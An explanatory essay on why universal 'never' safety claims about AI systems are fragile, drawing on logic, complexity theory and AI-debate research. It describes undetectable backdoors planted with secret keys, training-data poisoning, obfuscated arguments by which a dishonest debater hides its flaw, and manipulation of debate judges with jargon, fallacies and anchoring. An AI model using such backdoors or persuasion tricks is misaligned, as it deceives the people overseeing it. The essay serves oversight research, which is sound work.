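# Universal safety claims about AI systems and their fragility to a single counterexample

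## What do "never" claims and "at least once" claims each require?

A universal safety claim is a claim that an AI system never does a certain bad thing, whatever input it receives. Such claims are attractive because they allow no exceptions, but this also means that a single failure makes them false. The theory of AI debate gives a precise sense in which a verdict can be fragile. Whether a verdict on a universal safety claim is fragile in this sense depends on what it takes to establish the claim and what it takes to refute it.

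Consider a coding assistant, a language model that writes program code when a user asks for it. Its developer claims that it never inserts a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) on any request. A critic claims that it inserts one on some request. They cannot both be right, and they cannot both be wrong, because each claim is the exact negation of the other. Symbols make this easy to see. Write D for the set of requests that the claim covers, which is its domain, and V(x) for the statement "the assistant inserts a vulnerability when it answers request x". The developer's claim is then

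∀x ∈ D: ¬V(x)

and the critic's claim is

∃x ∈ D: V(x).

∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", ∈ means "in" and ¬ means "not". Logicians call ∀ and ∃ quantifiers, the developer's claim universal and the critic's claim existential. Putting ¬ in front of the critic's claim gives "there is no request in D on which the assistant inserts a vulnerability", which is the developer's claim. The negation of "never" is therefore "at least once", so the critic doesn't need to show that the assistant fails often.

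A counterexample is an input in the domain on which the system does the bad thing, and one is enough to disprove a "never" claim. UT Austin's *Counterexamples*, part of a logic textbook, gives the example of the claim that for any two rational numbers x and y there is a number z equal to x/y. This claim is false because it fails when y is 0, even though it holds for infinitely many pairs.

An exercise in the same textbook, about an invented animal called the zamzow and an invented disease, shows how unequal the burdens are. Two sick zamzows, Alfred and Reggie, refute the claim that no zamzow has the disease, though one would be enough. A sick animal of another species does not refute it, because the claim covers only zamzows. A healthy zamzow named Peapod does not refute the claim that some zamzow has the disease. Refuting that claim requires a general statement, such as that only bears get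 the disease.

The coding assistant's critic can prove the "at least once" claim with a single request and the code that came back, once a reviewer has confirmed the flaw. The developer's "never" claim is harder to prove, because the developer must either check every request or find a general argument that covers them all. Checking every request is impractical even if requests are short. If the assistant reads text in pieces, called tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible requests of exactly 100 tokens. A general argument can be easy to make when the system is simple. Suppose the assistant could only return one of ten stored snippets, and a reviewer had found all ten free of flaws in every use. The developer could then assert "never" after ten checks. Real assistants compose their code freely, so no argument this simple is available for them.

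### Popper's asymmetry, and the reply to it

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this imbalance. He argued that seeing any number of white swans does not justify concluding that all swans are white. Universal statements are "never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements". By modus tollens, an ordinary rule of logic, if a theory implies that something will happen and it does not happen, the theory is false. For Popper, a theory that passes its tests has only survived for the time being. Existential claims show the reverse pattern. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to find one in a particular place does not establish that there is none somewhere else.

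Popper had in mind laws of nature, which apply at all places and times. A coding assistant with a limit on request length can receive only finitely many different requests, so checking every one would, in principle, prove a "never" claim about it. The two kinds of claim would then differ only in how much checking they require, but with 10^470 possible requests, checking them all is impossible in practice.

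The best-known objection to Popper is that a counterexample may not refute the hypothesis being tested. It goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem, whose point about physics the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with background assumptions, for example about how the instruments work. A failed prediction shows that something in the combination is wrong, but not what. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They also tried to explain Mercury's orbit with an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, but that explanation failed.

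A report of a vulnerability also depends on the assumptions that the code came from this version of the assistant, that the flaw was not already in the user's files, that the scanner did not raise a false alarm, and that the request belongs to D. A developer who wants to keep the word "never" can dispute any of these assumptions, and will sometimes be right to do so.

Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, conceded that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because someone can always call the results unreliable. He therefore proposed that scientists decide in advance not to rescue a theory with a convenient extra hypothesis or a quiet change of definition. He would count a theory as refuted only when researchers had found a reproducible effect that contradicts it, not after a single odd observation.

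Taken literally, this last demand fits safety claims badly. An assistant that writes vulnerable code once has made "never" false, even if it never does so again. Other people need to be able to repeat the inspection, which requires the saved request, the saved code and a record that ties both to the model. Popper's rule is more useful here for deciding when to accept a reported failure as genuine than for deciding how often the failure must recur.

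### What the claim must fix before anyone tests it

A developer can easily change a loose definition without anyone noticing. Before testing starts, the developer therefore has to settle which requests the claim covers, what counts as inserting a vulnerability, and what "never" means for a system whose answers vary from one run to the next.

Engineers who try to prove properties of neural networks mathematically cannot avoid specifying the inputs and the acceptable outputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form of a safety property:

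x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out.

In words, if the input x is in the set D_in, then the network's output f(x) is in the set D_out. In the standard example, adversarial robustness, D_in contains every alteration of one given input up to some small magnitude ε, and D_out contains the outputs that leave its classification unchanged. A proof covers only the inputs within ε of that one. For the coding assistant, the developer has to decide whether D includes long conversations, requests in languages other than English, or files in which an attacker has planted instructions. If the developer had short, honest requests in mind and the critic tests with hostile files, they are arguing about different claims.

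The bad outcome is harder to define for code than for a classifier. A sample program for beginners may contain a password in plain text. A function may be safe only if the code that calls it checks the input first. A teacher of computer security may ask for a flawed program on purpose. Competent reviewers could disagree about all of these cases. Where they do, the critic's advantage shrinks, because one case proves an "at least once" claim only if someone can confirm that the outcome was bad.

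Random sampling is the least obvious of the difficulties. A language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that the network computes from the text so far. The same request can bring back clean code in the morning and flawed code in the afternoon, so V(x) is not yet a definite statement about x. The literal repair is to bring in the random choices as a second variable, r:

∀x ∈ D ∀r: ¬V(x, r).

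Requiring a vulnerable program to have zero probability is nearly useless for ordinary models. The softmax, the standard formula for turning a network's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens, every program short enough to fit in an answer, including the vulnerable ones, has some chance of appearing, even if it is one in 10^200. The "never" claim then fails for a reason that has almost nothing to do with how safe the assistant is. The developer can restrict the claim to runs with the randomness switched off, but customers may not use the product that way. Or the developer can claim only that the probability of a vulnerability on each request is below some ceiling, which changes what a single observed failure proves.

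### Short proofs of "yes" and short proofs of "no"

Suppose the developer and the critic have settled all this, have switched the randomness off, and can quickly check any one answer. The remaining imbalance is computational. Complexity theory, the study of how much computing a question needs as it grows, sorts yes-or-no questions by the proofs their answers allow. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. The class coNP is the mirror image, and a lecture note from IIT Guwahati, an Indian university, defines it as the questions for which every "no" has a short refutation.

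A logical formula with 300 true-or-false variables has about 2 × 10^90 possible assignments of values. The question of whether some assignment makes the formula true is in NP, since anyone who knows such an assignment can write it down in 300 letters. The question of whether every assignment makes it true is in coNP. A single assignment that makes the formula false shows that the answer is no, but without a better method, showing that the answer is yes requires trying them all.

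The question "Is it true that no input fails?" also belongs to coNP. A failing input proves that the answer is "no", but no known kind of short proof is always available when the answer is "yes". Nobody knows whether one exists, because whether NP and coNP are the same class is an open problem. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, which would mean that the hardest questions in coNP do not always have short proofs of "yes". Particular cases may still have them, as the assistant with ten snippets does.

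For formal models of neural networks, the connection with logic is exact. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the existential question, whether some permitted input leads to a specified kind of output, is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. NP-hard means at least as hard as any problem in NP. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, works out the universal side for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. From a formula made of m conditions, called clauses, that must all hold together, Wurm builds a network that counts how many clauses an assignment satisfies, subtracts m − 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. The network outputs 1 for any assignment that satisfies all m clauses. If no assignment does, the output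 is 0 on every input, including those between "true" and "false", because their count is no higher than that of the assignment they round to. So a quick general method for proving "this network never outputs anything above 0" could also be used to prove quickly that a formula has no solution.

These results concern the worst case over all networks of a given type, and those networks are far simpler than a language model. The results are a reason not to expect a general shortcut, but they don't rule out a proof of safety for a particular assistant. In practice, tools for proving universal properties have improved quickly, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), although *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge.

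One example proves a "there is" claim only if the example itself is easy to check. Wurm also considers backdoors, where a fixed patch makes the network put every input carrying it into one chosen class. The claim that a backdoor exists has the form ∃∀ (there is a patch such that, for every input, the attack works), so someone who produces a patch must still prove that it works on every input. Wurm shows that, when the patch must come from a finite set of values, deciding whether a backdoor exists is one level above coNP in the standard ranking of difficulty.

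### Debate before a judge

A person who has to rule on claims like these may know much less than the AI systems involved. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems in that situation. Two systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then gives a verdict on which of them provided the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, the debaters are asked where the judge should go on holiday, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, not a full list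 of reasons for and against each place.

Irving and colleagues described the power of the method with the same quantifiers. If the judge is a fast algorithm and a single system presents evidence, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x, the class NP. An opponent who can reply adds a ∀, and each further exchange adds another quantifier. With enough rounds and perfect play, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, a very large class that contains both NP and coNP. They called these results only analogies and did not expect trained systems to reach that limit.

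In a debate about the coding assistant, the critic can support its claim by naming a request, and the judge can then check the resulting code. The debater defending "never" has no single example that would establish its claim. It can contest any case its opponent brings, and otherwise it wins because the opponent, despite having every incentive to find a failure, hasn't found one. The judge can rely on that result only if the opponent would find any failure that exists. Real training doesn't guarantee this, as perfect play would, so the judge would reach the wrong verdict if there were a failure that neither debater could find.

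## When can a debater win by showing the failure?

In logic, a critic of the coding assistant needs only one request that returns vulnerable code. To win a debate with that request, however, the critic has to find it with the available computing power, the judge has to recognise the code as vulnerable, and the request has to fall within the domain that the developer's claim covers. If any of these conditions is not met, the judge sees no demonstrated failure, just as in a debate about a perfectly safe assistant.

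### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The original theory of debate avoids the difficulty of finding a failing request by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues proved their PSPACE result under this assumption. Such a critic could run the assistant on all 10^470 requests of 100 tokens, so if it named no failing request, the judge could safely rule that the assistant never fails.

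Their example of counting prime numbers shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Under the rules, she must split the count, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the range from 9 to 16, which contains only two. She splits again, claiming two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and he disputes 9 to 12, where the only prime is 11. After two more splits, she has to defend the claim that 9 is prime, and the judge checks that single number. Each split halves the range, so a hundred splits would be enough for a count over 2^100 numbers.

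Bob wins because he always knows which half contains the lie. The fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^100 steps, or 10^30, to count exactly the primes with up to 200 binary digits. If Bob can't do that much work, he has to guess, and a wrong guess moves the debate to a range that Alice has counted correctly.

Irving and colleagues also worried that one debater might be stronger than the other, and suggested giving both the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training). They considered letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which should make an intentional lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Access to the activations would help a critic whose opponent is hiding a request it knows will fail, but not if neither debater knows of one.

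### Writing the whole argument down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, objected that if debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power, debate rules can work in theory even when an honest debater can win only by searching through every possible solution. Because no real system could do that, they required the honest debater to win using roughly the computing power needed to solve the problem, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

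In the simplest version of the method, one debater writes out the complete record of a computation that takes T steps. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step and the few earlier entries it depends on. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of work, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the record is. For example, if an AI system drafted a long contract and argued for it clause by clause, a person would rule on one disputed point instead of reading the whole document. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because the record contains the wrong step and the opponent can find it by reading through.

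This guarantee depends on a record short enough for someone to write. A test of every 100-token request would need 10^470 entries, so the method helps the developer only if there is a far shorter argument that the failure never occurs.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle claims of the form "there is a solution" by having the debater present a witness, which here would be the failing request. They prove that an honest debater wins efficiently when given the witness. So a critic that already has a failing request is safe from an opponent who tries to argue it away, but the theorem does not help the critic find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their results cover computations that a person could have verified by reading the full record, and beyond that they expect a difficulty that Barnes and Christiano had described four years earlier.

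### A number that must have a factor

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, used factoring to illustrate the difficulty. For a small example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime, when it is actually 83 × 97. A number that is not prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 89.7, so the claim amounts to "no number from 2 to 89 divides 8,051". The debater splits this universal claim into eight subclaims: no factor from 2 to 12, none from 13 to 23, and so on, ending with none from 79 to 89. The first seven are true, but the last is false because 83 divides 8,051.

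The honest debater can show that 8,051 is not prime without looking for a factor. By a theorem of Fermat's, if p is an odd prime, then 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. For 8,051 the calculation gives

2^8050 ≡ 2274 (mod 8051),

which means a remainder of 2,274. Twelve squarings and eight doublings are enough to get there, if one keeps only the remainder each time. So 8,051 has a factor, and at least one of the eight subclaims is false. The calculation doesn't reveal which one.

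With a number this small, the honest debater can try the primes in order and reach 83 on the twenty-third division. Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. Its square root is about 10^308, so a computer making 10^18 divisions a second would need about 10^290 seconds to try every number up to it. The best published methods for ordinary computers are far faster, but still much too slow. A test like Fermat's needs only about 2,000 squarings, which take a fraction of a second.

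In one example, the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, with X chosen so that both debaters think the two subclaims are equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that one of them is false. If it could always tell which, it could repeat the process on ever smaller ranges and factor the number. Instead, it can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof that the primality test works. A judge who checks steps at random will find that every step of the honest argument is correct and that almost every step of the dishonest one is too. If one subclaim in a thousand is false, a hundred random checks will miss it about nine times out of ten.

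Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. An honest debater might convince the judge that mistakes in a primality proof are easy to find and that factors of a huge number are not. The lack of objections would then count in favour of the primality proof but mean little for the other argument. The example also shows that a critic can sometimes prove an "at least once" claim without producing an instance, provided the judge accepts indirect proof. A rule requiring the critic to produce a factor would give the wrong verdict on RSA-2048.

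A developer can split a "never" claim in the same way, into "no failure on requests about databases", "no failure on requests about web pages" and thousands more. If the critic has good reason to believe that somebody tampered with the training data, it knows that one of these subclaims is probably false. But its evidence is weaker than a remainder of 2,274, and it can't show a request that causes a failure.

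### The 2020 experiments with human debaters

Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in debates between people over physics questions, such as ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Judges recruited online had to answer all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not settle the question on their own.

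At first, the dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The experimenters therefore made both sides state explicit claims and object to particular ones, and each round then went deeper into one disputed claim. Other rules dealt with misleading implications, ambiguity and endless repetition, but none dealt with what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can feasibly locate the flaw.

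A dishonest debater can use a simple method to build an argument whose flaw is hard to locate. The debater starts from a wrong answer and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the process for each of these two statements. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, in which the argument rests on four statements after two rounds. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. With more rounds, the debater can make the chance that any particular statement is false as small as they want.

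As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments were no easier to judge. Two examples already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument laid out, and the widest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent. A judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent sure of such a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

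The post describing the experiments includes worked examples but no win rates, and the discussion under it suggests that nobody had systematically shown the arguments to other experts. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can produce obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, outside cryptography, but poor evidence of how often such arguments would win.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough, relative to the debaters' computing power, that they could find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it contains many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. In complexity theory terms, limiting debaters to realistic computing power reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, a class much like NP in which the judge may also use random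 numbers. Researchers have since designed a protocol called prover-estimator debate, partly to avoid obfuscated arguments. In its research agenda on *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still considers every existing debate protocol insufficient in at least some way.

### Triggers that no search can find

In the factoring example, a fast test shows that a factor exists. There may be no such test for a hidden trigger, a rare input feature that makes a model misbehave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company can keep a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. This backdoor uses a secret key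 instead of the fixed patch that Wurm considered. The bank tests the classifier on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that if unforgeable digital signatures exist, as nearly all of internet security assumes, an attacker can put a backdoor into any model so that someone who can only query it has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. The paper also proves that, for two kinds of learning method, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to the complete classifier and its training data. This second result assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

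If two debaters and a judge could reliably reach the right verdict on such a model in a feasible amount of time, without any of them holding the key, their debate would be an efficient detector. The theorem rules out such a detector. The critic can't produce the altered application, and unlike the honest debater with RSA-2048, it can't even establish that it should object.

It is less clear how far these results extend. Both are about classifiers, and the one for a fully inspected model covers only simple learning methods. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore presented it as a proof of concept and left open whether it extends to other popular training algorithms. Most encryption also needs large circuits, but researchers might come to understand a model as a small circuit that calls on rough rules of thumb. In its agenda, AISI asks whether the hardness results would still hold in that case.

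Attackers who can only tamper with training data have less power. The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who marks training examples according to a secret rule, so that the model learns to misbehave on inputs that satisfy the rule. A training procedure that teaches a model the rule from labelled examples is also an algorithm for learning the rule, so a defender who knows the procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easy rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. With a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance.

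The defender in this result already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko states that the result covers only reconstruction, not detecting a backdoor or producing a first trigger. For debate, this means a critic with a good collection of failing requests can probably work out the rule behind them and produce more, but the result doesn't help a critic who has none.

In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) posed this search as a separate research problem. A context is the text that a model receives, and the task is to find contexts in which a given model behaves badly, without knowing beforehand what they look like. Anyone who finds one can confirm it from the model's output, but Irving and colleagues expected the search to need access to the model's internals, and at the time no method worked. They thought the problem was potentially easier than getting a model to reveal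 everything it knows, because it assumes that somebody can recognise a bad context on seeing it. Even a search that took a great deal of compute would be useful, since developers could run it occasionally and use the results to train classifiers that need less.

### Stopping a trigger without finding it

If the search is infeasible, a developer may still be able to catch the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this with a game. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and a function f from some class, which stands for the clean model. Chance then draws a trigger x* from D. The attacker replaces f with another function f* from the class such that

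P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*),

where x is a random input from D. In words, the two functions differ on at most a small fraction ε of inputs, and the trigger is one of them. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The class is defendable if some strategy gets this right with high probability.

The trigger must be drawn at random, because attackers who could choose it could make the clean and altered functions interchangeable, and the defender could only guess. With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of success is 1 − ε × VC, up to a constant factor in the error. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, the chance of error is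 on the order of one in a million. The defender collects the function's answers on random inputs, learns from them what it should answer on the suspect input, and compares that with its actual answer. Almost all the collected answers are clean, so a mismatch suggests a trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

Realistic limits on computing power make defence harder. Christiano and colleagues showed that an efficient defence still exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. Under cryptographic assumptions, there is no efficient defence for the class of all circuits of moderate size, which is broad enough to contain neural networks. That leaves open whether a defence exists for the networks that ordinary training produces.

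Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, went further and removed backdoors without detecting them. They started from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (it keeps only the last two digits) and gets 15 percent of sums wrong, including 37 + 45, which an attacker has corrupted. The user can get that sum indirectly by picking a random number, say 20, and asking the program for 37 + 20, then 45 − 20, then the sum of the two results, 57 + 25 = 82. Each of the three answers has about a 15 percent chance of being wrong, so the final result is right at least 55 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

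The method works because the structure of addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended it to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple Boolean functions. They assume nothing about the model that they can't check directly, but the correct answers must have this structure. They guarantee answers that are accurate on average, though not necessarily on each input, and that stay essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. They describe their evidence as preliminary. Nobody has shown that the right response to a programming request has a structure of this kind, so the method probably can't be applied to the coding assistant for now.

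Neither approach gives the critic a request to show as a counterexample. If the developer deploys the assistant behind a filter that stops triggers, the claim worth debating is about the assistant and filter together. The claim that the assistant alone never fails could still be false even if nobody can show it.

### Recognising a bad output

If the critic finds a failing request, it can demonstrate some vulnerabilities with a working attack, such as an input that makes the program reveal a password. This spares the judge most of the work. Other faults, such as an encryption routine that is slightly weaker than it should be, are harder to demonstrate, so the judge depends on the debaters to explain why the code is bad.

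Irving and colleagues saw this as an open question about people. They worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They also described a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the judge has to check a logical step full of words they don't understand. One of their suggestions was a majority vote of several judges. Voting works well if judges make independent mistakes, but AISI's agenda warns that human biases are strongly correlated across judges and treats systematic human error as a major problem for debate.

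Honest disagreement between reviewers is easier to handle. In a version of the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater can state what share of people would call a step flawed, such as three quarters. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks a sample of raters and compares their answers with the stated share. The guarantee holds only if small errors in these shares can't add up to a large change in the final answer. An average over many people meets this condition, but a result that depends on whether an odd or even number of them said yes does not, because one person's answer can flip it.

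Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how easily presentation sways a judge. They had language models debate detective stories with known culprits, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, using logical fallacies or anchoring the judge to early information. The rewritten side was right in only some of these debates. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

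The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30 percent of participants could say which side was using a biased style, and 48 percent of them voted for that side, compared with 63 percent of the other participants.

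Judges were also right more often when the honest side spoke first (63 percent of the time) than when it spoke second (41 percent). Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but they used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each, so the two stories in which the honest side spoke second may have been harder to judge.

The 8.6 points are probably not a fair estimate for debates in general. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and they told the debaters which tricks to use. It is unknown whether debaters would learn such tricks in training. In detective stories, both sides also interpret the same clues, and neither can produce an exhibit that settles the case. One result suggests that concrete evidence helps. Participants who said they had relied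 on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for other participants who explained their choice. This is only a correlation, and careful readers may both notice physical evidence and judge well. Still, a critic with a request, the code and a working attack is in a much better position than one who has to rely on style.

### Keeping the exhibit inside the domain

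A critic can find a request, convince the judge that the resulting code is dangerous, and still lose because the request lies outside D. If the developer left D vague, the judge has no good way to decide whether excluding the request is a fair reading of the claim or a way to avoid the counterexample.

Barnes and Christiano saw a general form of this problem in their debates. A dishonest debater would make an ambiguous statement early on and later give it whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know what has been argued since, and point out any inconsistency to the judge. For the physics questions themselves, they added a person who did not see the debate and only decided what the question meant. A safety claim could also have someone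 who decides whether a request belongs to the domain without knowing whether the assistant failed on it.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues gives some idea of how much it matters to fix a claim in advance. Two AI debaters saw a handwritten digit and revealed it one pixel at a time to a judge, a small neural network. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of games with six pixels. When the liar didn't have to name a digit, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for it, the honest debater won 74.4 percent. A developer who may decide after the fact which requests count has a freedom similar to that of the liar in the second version.

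The domain also determines which search methods can help the critic. Programs that adjust an input piece by piece can make many language models produce almost any output, but the inputs are often gibberish. Such a string is a valid counterexample to a claim about "any input", although it may reveal little about what the assistant does for its users. If the claim covers only requests that a person might plausibly write, the critic needs a natural-sounding request that causes a failure. *ContextBench* (2026), a set of tests for methods that search for bad contexts, scores both how strongly a context brings out the targeted behaviour and how fluent it is. The leading methods had trouble achieving both, though two improved versions of one method did well. Narrowing the claim to natural requests therefore makes the critic's search harder. It also excludes any hidden trigger that consists of an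 odd string of characters, even though an attacker could still type it in.

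## Is the verdict "it never happens" knife-edge?

A debater who defends "never" has no single example to show, so they usually argue by splitting the claim into smaller ones that a judge can assess. The verdict on the whole then depends on the verdicts on the parts, and it is knife-edge if tiny errors about the parts can reverse it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, and propose a form of debate in which an honest debater's guaranteed reward depends on ρ. In July 2026 they corrected an error in their first definition of stability. With the corrected definition, we can calculate exactly how fragile a "never" verdict is.

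### How prover-estimator debate works

In older forms of debate, the opponent has to find the false part of a claim that has been split into subclaims, which an obfuscated argument can make infeasible. Prover-estimator debate makes the opponent's task easier. The prover, Alice, splits the claim, and her opponent, the estimator Bob, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then chooses where the debate goes next.

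Suppose the developer's claim covers a fixed list of a million requests, and the judge can check the assistant's answer to any one of them. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether it is true that the assistant never inserts a vulnerability on these requests. Bob gives his probability that it is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into ten subclaims, each saying that one batch of 100,000 requests is free of failures. She also says whether Bob's probability for the main claim was too high, too low or about right.
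3. Bob gives probabilities for the ten subclaims. Each may depend on the answers to the earlier ones, so he can say, for example, that exactly one batch is bad and that he doesn't know which.
4. Alice picks the batch on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken. That subclaim becomes the new main claim, Bob's probability for it carries over, and they return to step 2.
5. After six splits, a single request remains. The judge checks it and compares the result with Bob's last probability.

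Alice first receives a small reward if her answer matches a "yes" or "no" drawn at random using Bob's first probability. Each later round tests whether Bob contradicts himself. Suppose he gave 0.9 to the claim that a batch is clean, but his probabilities for its ten parts imply only 0.7. On average, Alice gains 0.2 times the weight of that round if she said 0.9 was too high, and loses the same amount if she said it was too low. In the last round, the judge's finding replaces the implied probability. Bob always receives the negative of Alice's reward.

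The weights grow by a factor of ρ each round. With d levels of splitting, the starting payment is 1/ρ^(d+1), the first round has weight 1/ρ^d, and the last round, in which the judge rules, has weight 1.

### What a lying prover can gain

The theory's two halves are soundness, which means that Alice can't profit from lying, and completeness, which means that she can secure a reward by telling the truth. Only completeness requires a stable argument.

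To see why soundness doesn't, suppose that one of the million requests fails, and that both debaters know this but neither knows which one. Alice claims "never" anyway. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one of the ten batches is bad, with each equally likely, so each batch has a 0.9 chance of being clean. If Alice bets that 0.9 is too low for the batch she picks, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares the situation to reviewing a program written as one giant function, which is probably full of bugs that neither the reviewer nor the programmer can locate.

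Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general. For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell apart from the truth, on average over the questions. The proof starts with a Bob who guesses uniformly. Each time a test built from Alice's strategy separates his probabilities from the correct answers, they are adjusted to remove the difference. This takes few enough adjustments that the final Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. Against him, she earns almost nothing from the individual rounds and collects the starting payment only about as often as her answers are right. The result doesn't depend on how the subclaims combine into the main claim, so it holds for fragile arguments too.

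The guarantee has limits that matter for a safety verdict. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure that constructs him, because each adjustment uses the true answers. His size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, so Alice has to split claims into a few parts at a time. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so a developer's single question about one assistant could be among the few that Alice answers wrongly. The theory also assumes that Bob has access to whatever Alice knows. In the discussion under the 2025 post, Irving said that a much stronger Alice could steer arguments in ways Bob couldn't defend against.

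### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

Now suppose that all million requests are safe and Alice truthfully says so. Bob can repeat his earlier answers, giving the main claim a probability of 0 and each batch 0.9. He is consistent, so Alice earns nothing in the first round. She picks a batch she knows is clean. Bob gives each of its ten parts a probability of 0.99 and says that at most one of them is bad, which again implies exactly 0.9 for the batch.

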